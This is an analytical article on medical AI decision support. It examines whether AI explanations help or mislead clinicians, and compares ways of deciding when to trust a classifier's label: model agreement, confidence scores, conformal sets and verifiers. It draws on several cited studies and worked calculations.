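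Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, about the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, attributes this to expertise. In it, Xu argues that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers can treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

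That may be true, but this experiment is a weak test of it because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer, she has deferred to the AI, but her score stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Each physician saw two or three such images. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of getting them all wrong, and would count as deferential without having deferred. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had lower accuracy to begin with, and it weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the physicians on the same task.

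One clear benefit of the explanations was that physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or call a specialist, so this might be more useful in a clinic than a few points of accuracy on photographs.

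The table gives the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction in each trial.

| Trial | Participants | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step text | +7.2 points |
| *JAMA* trial, ordinary model | Hospital clinicians | Highlighted X-ray | +1.5 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Clinicians judging skin lesions | Named features, marked on the image | +0.9 points |
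| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Written text | +2.9 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Written text | −8.1 points |

Only the radiologists' gain is statistically significant, and it includes the benefit of more accurate diagnoses. In all these trials, the explanation supported the label on the screen, as it would under an explanation gate.

### Why the results differ

Experience protects clinicians somewhat against wrong advice, but less than the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study might suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell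 from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a hospital's first few weeks with software that works well early on. An explanation gate could have the same effect if doctors learn that a label shown with an explanation is usually right. In the diabetes test, such a label would be wrong for 22% of patients, close to the 30% error rate in the later mammograms.

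Less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased output removed much of that gain, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants proposed giving less experienced doctors more detailed explanations. That would suit these doctors when the software is right, but they are also the most likely to believe its errors.

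Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but participants who saw the AI's diagnosis first generally deferred to it more. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians given written explanations. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of three or four people, and it relies on the same flawed measure of deference.

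Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. The recommendation and the earlier research are compatible if early suggestions influence doctors more, whether or not the suggestions are correct. It would then make sense to show advice early if the system is very accurate and later if it is mediocre.

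In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, when GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses adopted the wrong one 63–80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189, so length does not explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see five named options as a complete set and stop considering others.

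The ranked list also comes closest, in these trials, to showing a doctor an opposing argument. Every list contained four alternatives with reasons, but most radiologists still followed the top answer when it was wrong. Doctors might similarly ignore the second model's objection if a developer put it in small print under the classifier's label. However, one model wrote the whole list and ranked the alternatives lower itself, which is a weaker challenge than a separate model choosing a different label.

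The AI's error rate determines whether a persuasive explanation does more good than harm. For Xu and colleagues' lay participants, adding the text was worth 4.8 extra points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 extra points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right with probability q, then

Net benefit of the text = 4.8q − 6.5(1 − q)

The benefit is positive if q is above about 58%. At the experiment's 83% accuracy, the benefit is 2.9 points, the same as the observed difference.

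Suppose doctors using the diabetes system reacted to explanations as these lay people did. The forest is right for 75% of all patients, so showing a paragraph supporting its label for every patient would add about 2.0 points to accuracy. With a gate, the label is right for 78% of the patients who get a paragraph, and the gain for those patients is 2.3 points. Only 82% of patients get one, so the average gain across all patients is 1.9 points. The gate would make almost no difference to accuracy because even the labels it leaves unexplained are right 61% of the time, just above the break-even point. It would be more useful with a second model whose disagreement was a stronger sign of error.

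### Clinicians who want explanations when they disagree

Clinicians do not want an explanation for every patient. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. The design used a random forest and LIME, like the diabetes system, but the model was not running during the sessions and the three patients were hypothetical.

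One clinician described opening an explanation only if the AI rated a patient as high risk when they had judged the risk to be moderate or low. If the two ratings matched, they would probably not click. Wu and colleagues conclude that people want more transparency when a prediction conflicts with their own judgement, but they quote only this interview in support.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) studied clinicians who assess infants for cerebral palsy. When the software reached the same conclusion they had, the clinicians shrugged, with remarks such as "it's good to see that we agree with the machine." They wanted something to compare with their own judgement, not the technical details about the model that the developers had assumed they would want. The developers therefore considered marking the parts of each video that suggested a higher risk, so that the clinicians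 could watch them again.

Some of the HIV clinicians had a different use for explanations, which was to identify problems to act on, and this applies even when they agree with the prediction. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, that would be the problem to fix first. Another wanted to know how much homelessness contributed, so that a social worker could look for housing. A gate that removed the explanation would leave these clinicians with only a risk score, which they felt they could have estimated themselves.

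The participants in the user study of argumentative explanations also suggested adapting explanations to the complexity of the case. If they wanted more help with complex cases, an explanation gate does the opposite, because the two models are more likely to disagree on patients who are hard to classify, and the doctor gets only a label when the models disagree. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is hard to check, so withholding the explanation in a difficult case may not make doctors any more sceptical of the label.

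### When the doctor disagrees with the classifier

An explanation gate responds to disagreement between two models, but the clinician in the HIV study wanted an explanation after disagreeing with the prediction. These two kinds of disagreement often occur for different patients. A doctor may disagree with a label that both models chose, or agree with the classifier when the second model does not.

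When there are only two labels, a doctor who disagrees with the classifier sees the second model's explanation only if it favors the classifier's label over hers. If the second model chooses her label, the gate hides its explanation, so she never sees reasons to keep her view.

The diabetes test gives a rough idea of how often each would happen. Suppose a doctor judges the 154 patients before looking at the screen, is right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the models. She would disagree with the forest on about 54 patients.

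| Doctor disagrees with the forest | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models match, explanation shown | 22 | 20 |
| Models differ, explanation hidden | 9 | 3 |

She would read an explanation that contradicts her for 42 of these patients, and she would have been right about 22 of them. If the explanation persuaded her in any of those 22 cases, she would change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. For the other 12 patients, the hidden explanation would have supported her, and it would have been right nine times.

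Hiding the second model's argument works much better when the doctor agrees with the forest. The models would differ on about 16 such patients, and the second model would be right about only two of them. So its dissent would be worth showing only to a doctor who already doubts the forest's label. Real doctors would probably struggle with some of the same patients as the models, which would make both figures less favourable.

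Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that software give clinicians a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence, including features that conflict with the prediction, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would require clinicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's label. That would keep the label from influencing their first diagnosis, but it would add a step for every patient, including the many on whom the clinician and the AI agree.

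## Do other signals work better than agreement?

A second model costs money to run, and in the diabetes test by Mannocci and colleagues, requiring its agreement raised the forest's accuracy by only three percentage points. Either gate could use a different signal. The software could show an explanation, or accept a label, only when the classifier is confident or the explanation passes a check of its own. Most studies of these signals count wrong labels among the accepted cases, so they are more directly relevant to decision gates than to explanation gates.

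### How to compare two signals

A comparison of two signals is fair only if both are applied to the same predictions and accept the same share of them. A signal that accepts 30% of patients can have a low error rate simply because those patients are the easiest cases. Researchers therefore draw a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among accepted predictions at every level of coverage, the share accepted. The table shows ten invented patients, sorted by the classifier's confidence in its label.

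| Patient | Classifier's confidence | Second model matches | Classifier's label | Error rate down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | yes | right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | yes | wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 0.86 | yes | right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | no | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.75 | yes | right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.68 | yes | right | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.61 | yes | wrong | 22% |
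| 10 | 0.54 | no | wrong | 30% |

To draw the curve, a researcher accepts the prediction for only the first patient, then for the first two, and so on, and plots the error rate each time (last column). The curve jumps at patient 4, whom the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence, and then falls as correctly labelled patients are added.

A yes-or-no match gives only one combination of coverage and error rate. Here it accepts eight patients, two with wrong labels, so the error rate is 25% at 80% coverage. Confidence has an error rate of 12.5% at the same coverage, which makes it the better signal for these patients. A hospital with enough staff to review half its patients could also use confidence to choose which half to review. The match doesn't rank the eight patients it accepts, and picking three of them at random for review leaves the expected error rate among the other five at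 25%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by its average error rate, known as AURC. This is 0.14 for confidence, 0.26 for the match (with ties in random order) and 0.30 for a random order of all ten. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here, AUROC is 0.81 for confidence and 0.60 for the match.

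### The classifier's own confidence

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that vote for the label, and for a neural network, it is usually the probability of the chosen label. The score can rank patients well even if it is inaccurate as a probability, provided the classifier's mistakes have lower scores than its correct labels. For example, a classifier that gives 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time can still meet this condition.

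In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise nine types of tissue in patches cut from colon slides, then tested it on 7,180 patches from patients who were not in the training data. It was right on 91.1% of them. When they set aside the 15% of patches with the lowest confidence scores, it was right on 96.3% of the rest, so the discarded patches contained about 65% of its errors. In the diabetes test, mismatches flagged 18% of patients and caught 11 of the forest's 38 errors (29%). The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but an agreement check should have to identify errors better than the classifier's confidence does before a hospital pays for it.

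The label alone can also be a signal. In the diabetes test, the forest's "no diabetes" labels were right for 79 of 96 patients (82%) and its "diabetes" labels for 37 of 58 (64%). A gate that accepted only the "no diabetes" labels would cover 62% of patients and be right for 82% of them. A gate that picked the same number of patients at random from the matching cases would be right for 79%. The AUROC is 0.62 for the label and 0.57 for the match. The difference could be chance, but the second model did no better than the label alone at separating the forest's correct predictions from its errors. No hospital should use the label-only gate, though, because missed diabetes is the more harmful error.

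Confidence is a poor guide in cases like patient 4, where the classifier makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. Such cases are the best argument for consulting something other than the classifier.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can give a confidence figure with its answer. Sinhal and colleagues tested this on the same tissue patches with MedGemma, an open medical model from Google that reads images. It had no training on the task and was right on only 41% of patches in the first collection and 35% in the external one, far too few for clinical use. It also gave the same confidence for 96% of the patches. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 in the first collection and 0.53 in the external one.

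They then sent 1,800 patches from each collection through five versions of the prompt and counted how many of the five answers agreed. To compare signals, they averaged the accuracy on accepted patches over all levels of coverage. Accepting patches in order of agreement raised this average by 12 percentage points over a random order in the first collection and by 11 in the external one. Ordering them by stated confidence lowered it by 1 point in the first collection and raised it by 3 in the external one. In the first collection, MedGemma gave the same answer to all five prompts for 11% of patches and was right on 78% of those. When no more than two answers agreed, the most common answer was right 18% of the time.

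This signal only compares one model's answers with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that MedGemma makes under every prompt. All five answers were wrong on 22% of the patches where they were identical.

Most of the gain from agreement also came from a single prompt, which listed the tissue types alphabetically and required step-by-step reasoning. Without it, the gain fell from 12 points to 3 in the first collection and disappeared in the external one. Stated confidence became useful with that prompt alone. It beat a random order by 11 points in the first collection and 14 in the external one, using one query instead of five, although MedGemma's answers were then right only 27% of the time. With five prompts that differed only in wording, agreement gained 10 points in the first collection and 5 in the external one.

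A signal can do well on average over the whole curve but poorly at the coverage a hospital would use. In the external collection, setting aside the 10–30% of patches with the least agreement raised accuracy from 34.9% to at most 35.8%. At the same coverage, Gemma 3, the general model Google used to make MedGemma, gained 3 to 9 points when the signal was the confidence it stated in a single query. Stated confidence can therefore be useful, but a developer has to test it for each model and prompt.

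### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels instead of one. The developer chooses a permitted miss rate, such as 5%, and uses labelled patients who were not used to train the classifier to find cut-offs that meet it. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.30 for "diabetes" and 0.40 for "no diabetes". A patient with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 gets the set {diabetes}. A patient with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, which amounts to no answer.

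*Smarter Together* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents ConMIL, a system that combines such sets with a language model to read heart tracings and sleep recordings. A small specialised classifier produces the set and highlights the stretches of signal behind each label. If the set has one label, the language model interprets it. If it has several, the language model uses the highlights to choose among them. If it contains every possible label, the case goes to a clinician.

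With a 5% miss rate and the language model Qwen2-VL-7B, ConMIL was right on 94.9% of heart tracings when its set held one label and 70.6% when it held several. For sleep stages, the figures were 96.8% and 78.0%. A language model alone scored 46% on heart tracings and 13% on sleep stages, so nearly all the skill came from the specialised classifier.

ConMIL sent only 171 of 11,883 heart tracings and none of the 8,910 sleep recordings to a clinician. If a hospital acted on the rest automatically, nobody would check the uncertain heart tracings among them, where almost three in ten answers were wrong. It would be safer to send a clinician every case whose set has more than one label. For a yes-or-no question like diabetes, those cases would already go to a clinician, because a set with two labels contains every label.

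The 5% limit applies to all patients with a given diagnosis, while a decision gate would accept only those with a single-label set. Suppose there are two possible labels and 100 patients, of whom 60 get one label and 40 get both. The 40 sets with both labels always contain the correct one, so if the method misses the correct label for five patients, all five are among the 60, and about 8% of the accepted labels are wrong. The limit also assumes that new patients resemble those in the calibration data. Li and colleagues show that the permitted miss rate has to grow by an amount that depends on how much the two groups differ.

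A conformal set comes entirely from the classifier's probabilities, so it adds no new evidence about the patient. Its advantage over a plain confidence cut-off is that the developer can choose the miss rate in advance.

### Several classifiers and a learned gate

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities and picks the label with the highest average. In *DEGRE*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues added a small neural network that decides which of the ensemble's predictions to reject. They trained it on held-out images to predict whether the ensemble was wrong, using the ensemble's confidence and a measure of disagreement among its classifiers.

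Across twelve sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images, this learned gate reduced AURC by an average of 68% compared with an ordinary confidence cut-off on the same ensemble. For bleeding inside the skull, with five classifiers, AURC fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043.

The disagreement measure is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so it measures how evenly the average is spread over the labels, not how much the classifiers differ. Suppose five classifiers all give one patient a 60% chance of bleeding. For another patient, three are certain of bleeding and two are certain there is none. The average is 60% in both cases and the entropy is the same, although the classifiers agree completely on the first patient and are split on the second. When there are only two labels, the entropy follows directly from the confidence, so it gives the gate no extra information. The gate can then improve on a confidence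 cut-off only by learning that predictions in some confidence ranges are less reliable than those with lower confidence, which is easy to get wrong with few validation images.

Some of the tests are also very small. The rejection rates on one set of head CTs are all multiples of one in 30, which implies 30 test images. The learned gate rejected two of these images and was right on 26 of the other 28. The ordinary cut-off rejected five and was right on 23 of the other 25. Both accepted two wrong predictions, so the learned gate's benefit at these settings was leaving three fewer images for a person to review.

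Nguyen Hong and colleagues have shown that a gate trained on a model's past mistakes is promising, but they have not shown that disagreement within an ensemble adds anything beyond confidence. A developer could give the same kind of gate the forest's vote share and the second model's label as inputs, and fit the weight of each to the data.

### Two models that outline the same polyp

Agreement can be a matter of degree if the models produce more than a label. In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) studied software that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. They trained a second model of a different design on the same images and measured how much the two models' outlines overlapped. Their measure, the Dice score, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. It ranges from 0 for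 outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical outlines, so it can be used to rank every image and plot a full risk–coverage curve.

They tested the score on 1,223 images from four outside datasets, counting an outline as a failure if its Dice score against the expert's outline was below 0.5. They also tested two signals that need only the first model. The first signal was how often that model found nothing when rerun on flipped, blurred or brightened copies of the image. The second was how round the outline was.

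| Signal | AUROC, all 1,223 images | AUROC, 1,046 images without empty outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with second model | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Roundness of outline | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| Altered copies of the image | 0.905 | 0.621 |

The right-hand column is more useful because it omits 177 images in which the first model found no polyp. A rule that flagged every empty outline would have caught those failures without a second model. On the harder images, agreement was clearly better than either of the other signals. This is the strongest result in favour of agreement among these studies, because it compares the signals on the same images and predictions. However, Gupta and Singla did not include the first model's own confidence score, which is the obvious alternative and requires no extra computation.

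Gupta and Singla also tried other second models. One with the same design as the first model, but trained separately, scored 0.923 on all the images. Discarding the images where its outlines overlapped least with the first model's raised the average Dice score against the expert's outline from 0.73 for all images to 0.86 when 80% were kept and 0.91 when 50% were kept. The worst second model was MedSAM, a large medical model with a very different design, which scored 0.863. MedSAM needs a box to show it where to look, and Gupta and Singla drew that box around the first model's outline, so its answer depended on the first model's. A language model's explanation depends on the forest's answer in the same way if the model receives the forest's label before explaining it.

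### Scores from a model that only reads the answer

Two labels can't overlap by degrees, but the second model's probability for the classifier's label can serve the same purpose. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and another read the answer without writing anything. As it reads, the second model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_T, then

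Cross-model perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

A high perplexity means the second model gave the answer a low probability. For a one-word label, the formula reduces to 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that label. If it gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, and if it gives 0.05, the perplexity is 20. With two possible labels, a perplexity below 2 means the second model would have chosen the same label. Checking whether the labels match is therefore equivalent to applying a fixed cut-off of 2 to the perplexity, but the full score can also separate a firm match from a marginal one.

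Gorbett and Jana also tested the second model's entropy, which measures how uncertain its prediction is at each word, regardless of which word the first model wrote. They compared both scores with a simple check of whether the two models' answers matched. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the second model was at least five points more accurate than the first.

| Questions | Perplexity | Entropy | Plain match |
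|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| School mathematics | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

The plain match did best on all four sets, and the gap was widest in mathematics. The long chains of working in those answers do not seem to be the reason, because perplexity was no better at choosing which questions to pass to a stronger model when Gorbett and Jana scored only the final answers. The scores save time, since a language model can read an answer much faster than it can write one. This hardly helps with diagnosis, because a one-word label takes almost no time to write and an explanation gate needs the second model to write a paragraph in any case.

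These tests were not medical, and the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. When it was only one point more accurate, the AUROC of perplexity on one trivia test fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. The language model in the diabetes test was four points less accurate than the forest, which may partly explain why its match had an AUROC of only 0.57.

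These scores also require access to the model's probabilities, which are not always a better guide than the text it writes. Sinhal and colleagues read the probability MedGemma gave to each tissue label and found that, in the external collection, ranking patches by these probabilities was worse than ordering them at random. MedGemma gave high probabilities to "smooth muscle", its most common answer there, and that answer was right only 13% of the time.

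### Rejecting poor explanations

All the signals so far are used to judge the label, but a correct label can come with a bad explanation, as it did for the woman with a glucose reading of 187. In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Pesenti and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge the explanation itself. Each explanation is a list of feature weights from SHAP. Users rate each list as good or poor and mark any feature whose weight looks wrong. The software adds slightly altered copies of the rated lists to the training data, and the classifier learns to predict the rating of a new list. If the predicted quality is too low, the software withholds both the prediction and the explanation.

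On eight public datasets, the gate separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93. The predictor's confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 or less on six of them, so a confident prediction was little evidence of a good explanation. This is a reason to doubt that any test of the label can filter explanations well.

The ratings in that experiment came from a model, not from people. Stradiotti and colleagues trained another model on the same task and counted an explanation as poor if it differed too much from that model's explanation. In effect, their gate learned to predict whether two models' explanations would agree. In another test, football fans rated 1,050 explanations of how likely a shot was to score. The gate's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the best rival method. The fans often disagreed with one another, and Stradiotti and colleagues expect better results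 when one expert supplies all the ratings.

For medicine, the gate's main weakness is that it is trained on what raters find acceptable. If raters overlooked flawed reasoning, as the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial often did, the gate would learn to accept well-worded mistakes. The gate also uses only the weights, so it would not check the limit that the language model applied to the woman's glucose reading in the diabetes test. That limit was wrong, although the weight on glucose was reasonable.

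### A verifier for heart reports

A stricter approach limits what the language model may write. In *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that reports on heart tracings. A classifier gives a probability for each of 23 findings, and the system lists every finding whose probability is above a cut-off. A patient can have several findings at once, so the developers set the cut-off to limit the average share of true findings that the list misses to, for example, 10%.

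Ordinary software then writes a plain report containing only the listed findings, and a language model rewrites it in better prose. A rule-based verifier rejects the new version if it mentions an unlisted finding or contains anything that looks like a measurement. The language model then tries once more with a stricter prompt. If that fails too, the clinician sees the plain report.

The system missed about 10% of true findings in new patients, close to its limit. Pham and colleagues also tried adding evidence from similar past tracings when building the lists. This shortened the average list slightly, from 2.92 findings to 2.86, but did not improve the ranking of patients by reliability (AURC was 0.0968 with the evidence and 0.0952 without it). They do not report how often the verifier rejected a report.

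The verifier guarantees that the prose matches the list, but nearly six in ten of the listed findings are false alarms, as calculated from the published scores. The language model may describe any of these fluently. That is tolerable if clinicians treat the list as possibilities to check, as Pham and colleagues intend.

An explanation gate with such a verifier would have blocked the paragraph about the reading of 187 because it contained measurements, but it would also have blocked a correct paragraph that cited her glucose level. The verifier protects against invented findings by excluding most of what makes an explanation worth reading. The language model in this design also doesn't assess the case independently, so it can't provide a second opinion.

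### Guidance on the uncertain cases

An explanation gate removes the text when the two models conflict. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes nearly the reverse, called guided deferral. A language model reads a radiologist's report and gives the probability that the patient has a certain disorder, with the best reason for and the best reason against that conclusion. A second, small network estimates the same probability from the language model's internal state, and the system can use either estimate or their average.

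The system measures certainty as 2 × |p − 0.5|, so a probability of 0.95 gives 0.9 and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.2. It automatically handles cases above a chosen level of certainty and sends the rest to a person, along with the reasons on both sides. In the clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, the deferral message came with no guidance, and clinicians who read it missed more treatments than those working without AI. Giving reasons on both sides might prevent that, but nobody has shown that it does.

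Strong and colleagues ran a pilot study with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, using the 30 spinal MRI reports on which the system was least certain. Participants first made their own prediction and moved on to the next report if it matched the language model's. If it differed, they saw the guidance and could change or keep their answer. One of the HIV clinicians Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar.

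The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reasons in the guidance. Participants who see guidance also learn that the language model disagrees with them, and that alone could change their minds. A comparison group told only about the disagreement would have separated the two effects. Participants also never see guidance when they and the model make the same mistake.

### What each signal adds, and what it costs

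A signal adds information to agreement if it helps separate right labels from wrong ones among the patients whose labels match. In the ten invented cases, eight patients have matching labels, and two of those labels are wrong. Also requiring a confidence above 0.65 leaves seven patients, one with a wrong label. But the seven patients with the highest confidence also include only one wrong label, so using the second model did not improve on confidence alone here.

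| Signal | What it adds to a match | Labelled data | Extra computing per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | A ranking of the matching cases | Enough to set a cut-off | None |
| Conformal set | A miss rate chosen in advance | A calibration set | Almost none |
| Ensemble with learned gate | Possibly a better ranking than confidence | Held-out cases that include errors | Several classifiers |
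| Repeated prompts | How stable the language model's answer is | Enough to set a cut-off | About five queries |
| Probability from the second model | How strong the match is | Enough to set a cut-off | One reading of the answer |
| Gate trained on user ratings | Whether readers accept the explanation | Hundreds of rated explanations | Almost none |
| Verifier | Whether the text stays within the permitted findings | A calibration set for the list | One or two rewrites |

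The classifier's confidence should come first, because it needs no extra computation and can be thresholded to give any level of coverage. If the system already has a second model, that model's probability is the next most useful addition, since it turns a yes-or-no match into a ranking. Neither signal takes the content of the explanation into account. Only the user-trained gate and the verifier do, and they would not reliably distinguish a sound medical argument from one that is fluent but wrong.

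None of these studies compared its signal with an explanation gate. Gorbett and Jana came closest. They found that a plain match between two models' answers beat two more elaborate scores, but they tested general questions, and the second model was usually stronger than the first. The polyp study shows that agreement can beat single-model signals in medicine, though it did not test the most obvious of those signals.

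A first comparison of agreement with the forest's own confidence would need no new patients. Mannocci and colleagues could rank their 154 test patients by the share of the forest's trees that voted for the predicted label. The forest and the language model gave the same label for about 126 patients, and the forest was right for 99 of them. If it was right for more than 99 of the 126 patients with the highest vote shares, its confidence was the better signal on that test, and the language model was not needed to decide which labels to trust. Comparing how well the two signals select explanations would take more work, because doctors would have to grade the language model's paragraphs for all 154 patients, including those the gate would have hidden.

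## How can a test on past cases mislead?

Researchers compared all of these signals on past cases whose correct labels they already knew. A hospital using the software would not know the correct labels for new cases, so a test misleads if it uses them in a way the hospital can't. Zhou and Li's patient-message study is a useful example because its published counts are detailed enough to recalculate what its decision gate achieved.

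### A decision gate for patient messages

The four labels for the study's 300 messages were self-care at home, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician within 24–48 hours, and emergency referral. Six language models labelled every message. Zhou and Li then simulated a decision gate with five pairs of models, counting an unusable answer from either model in a pair as a mismatch.

| Pair | Sent to review | Accuracy on agreed messages | Better model alone | Gate, best case |
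|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 56.4% | 0.464 | 0.708 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 56.8% | 0.475 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, 4 examples | 36.0% | 59.9% | 0.464 | 0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, 4 examples | 35.0% | 53.8% | 0.475 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, 12 examples | 32.0% | 58.8% | 0.464 | 0.663 |

The last two columns give the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. Each label counts equally, however rare it is. Qwen3 appears with two prompts, one with four worked examples and the other with twelve.

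Even when two models agreed, they were wrong on more than 40% of messages. Across the five pairs, the models were right 91–98% of the time when both chose "self-care", but only 24–27% of the time when both chose "urgent review".

These are small or older models, and current ones would probably do better. But the pairs use each model's best-scoring prompt on the same 300 messages (plus one other prompt for Qwen3), which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new messages.

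### Labels that no clinician set

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the reference labels. Two researchers then reviewed all 300 and changed 114 of them (38%), but no clinician checked the result. Zhou and Li did not keep the two researchers' separate labels, so nobody can calculate how often they agreed with each other.

One of the tested models, Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from the same family as the model that drafted the labels. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, and the researchers left some of those mistakes in the labels, Haiku's score is too high. *False Confidence* (2026) measured how large this effect can be when nobody corrects the draft. A model's predicted outlines of neck bones in 76 images had a Dice score of 0.897 against experts' outlines, but 0.973 against outlines drawn by a second model, which had learned partly from the same expert labels. The effect on Haiku is probably much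 smaller because the researchers changed so many labels.

A different human reference can also change the results. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants working without AI were 60.4% accurate against a dataset's original labels and 78.4% accurate against an independent radiologist reference, on the 27 cases left after the researchers removed ambiguous ones. AI assistance raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points against the original labels and 2.4 against the radiologist reference, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The AI model was right on 77.8% of the 27 cases, the same accuracy as a program that always gives the more common label.

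### Reviewers who are never wrong

In the best-case column, the pairs score between 0.655 and 0.708, while no single model scores above 0.475. For the pairs' scores, Zhou and Li assumed that a person would label every escalated message correctly, so their simulation replaces the models' conflicting labels with the reference label. They call the result an upper bound and warn that real reviewers may do worse, especially because escalated messages are more ambiguous than average.

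The counts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama show how much of the gain depends on that assumption. The two models agreed on 172 of the 300 messages and were right on 97 of those. The other 128 went to review. Llama alone was right on 152 of the 300.

| Workflow | Correct labels out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 152 | 51% |
| Gate, reviewers always right | 225 | 75% |
| 128 random messages reviewed, reviewers always right | 215 | 72% |
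| Gate, reviewers right 70% of the time | 187 | 62% |
| Every message reviewed, reviewers right 70% of the time | 210 | 70% |

With perfect reviewers, the gate raises accuracy by 24 points. Sending the reviewers 128 messages at random, and using Llama's label for the rest, would raise it by 21 points, so choosing the messages by disagreement adds only about three points.

If reviewers are right 70% of the time, the gain over Llama alone falls from 24 points to less than 12. The gain disappears if they are right on only 43% of the 128 escalated messages, because Llama was right on 55 of them. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, the gate is also eight points less accurate than full human review, though it cuts their reading by 57%. That trade might be reasonable for a clinic with too many messages, but the clinic could not judge it from the best-case score alone.

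The 70% is only an illustration, because the study did not measure how accurate a reviewer would be. Specialists can disagree about this kind of judgement. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, even though they used the same guidelines and transcripts.

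Like the filter in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the simulation depends on ground truth, so it can't predict how well a gate would work in a clinic.

### Accuracy on the easier messages

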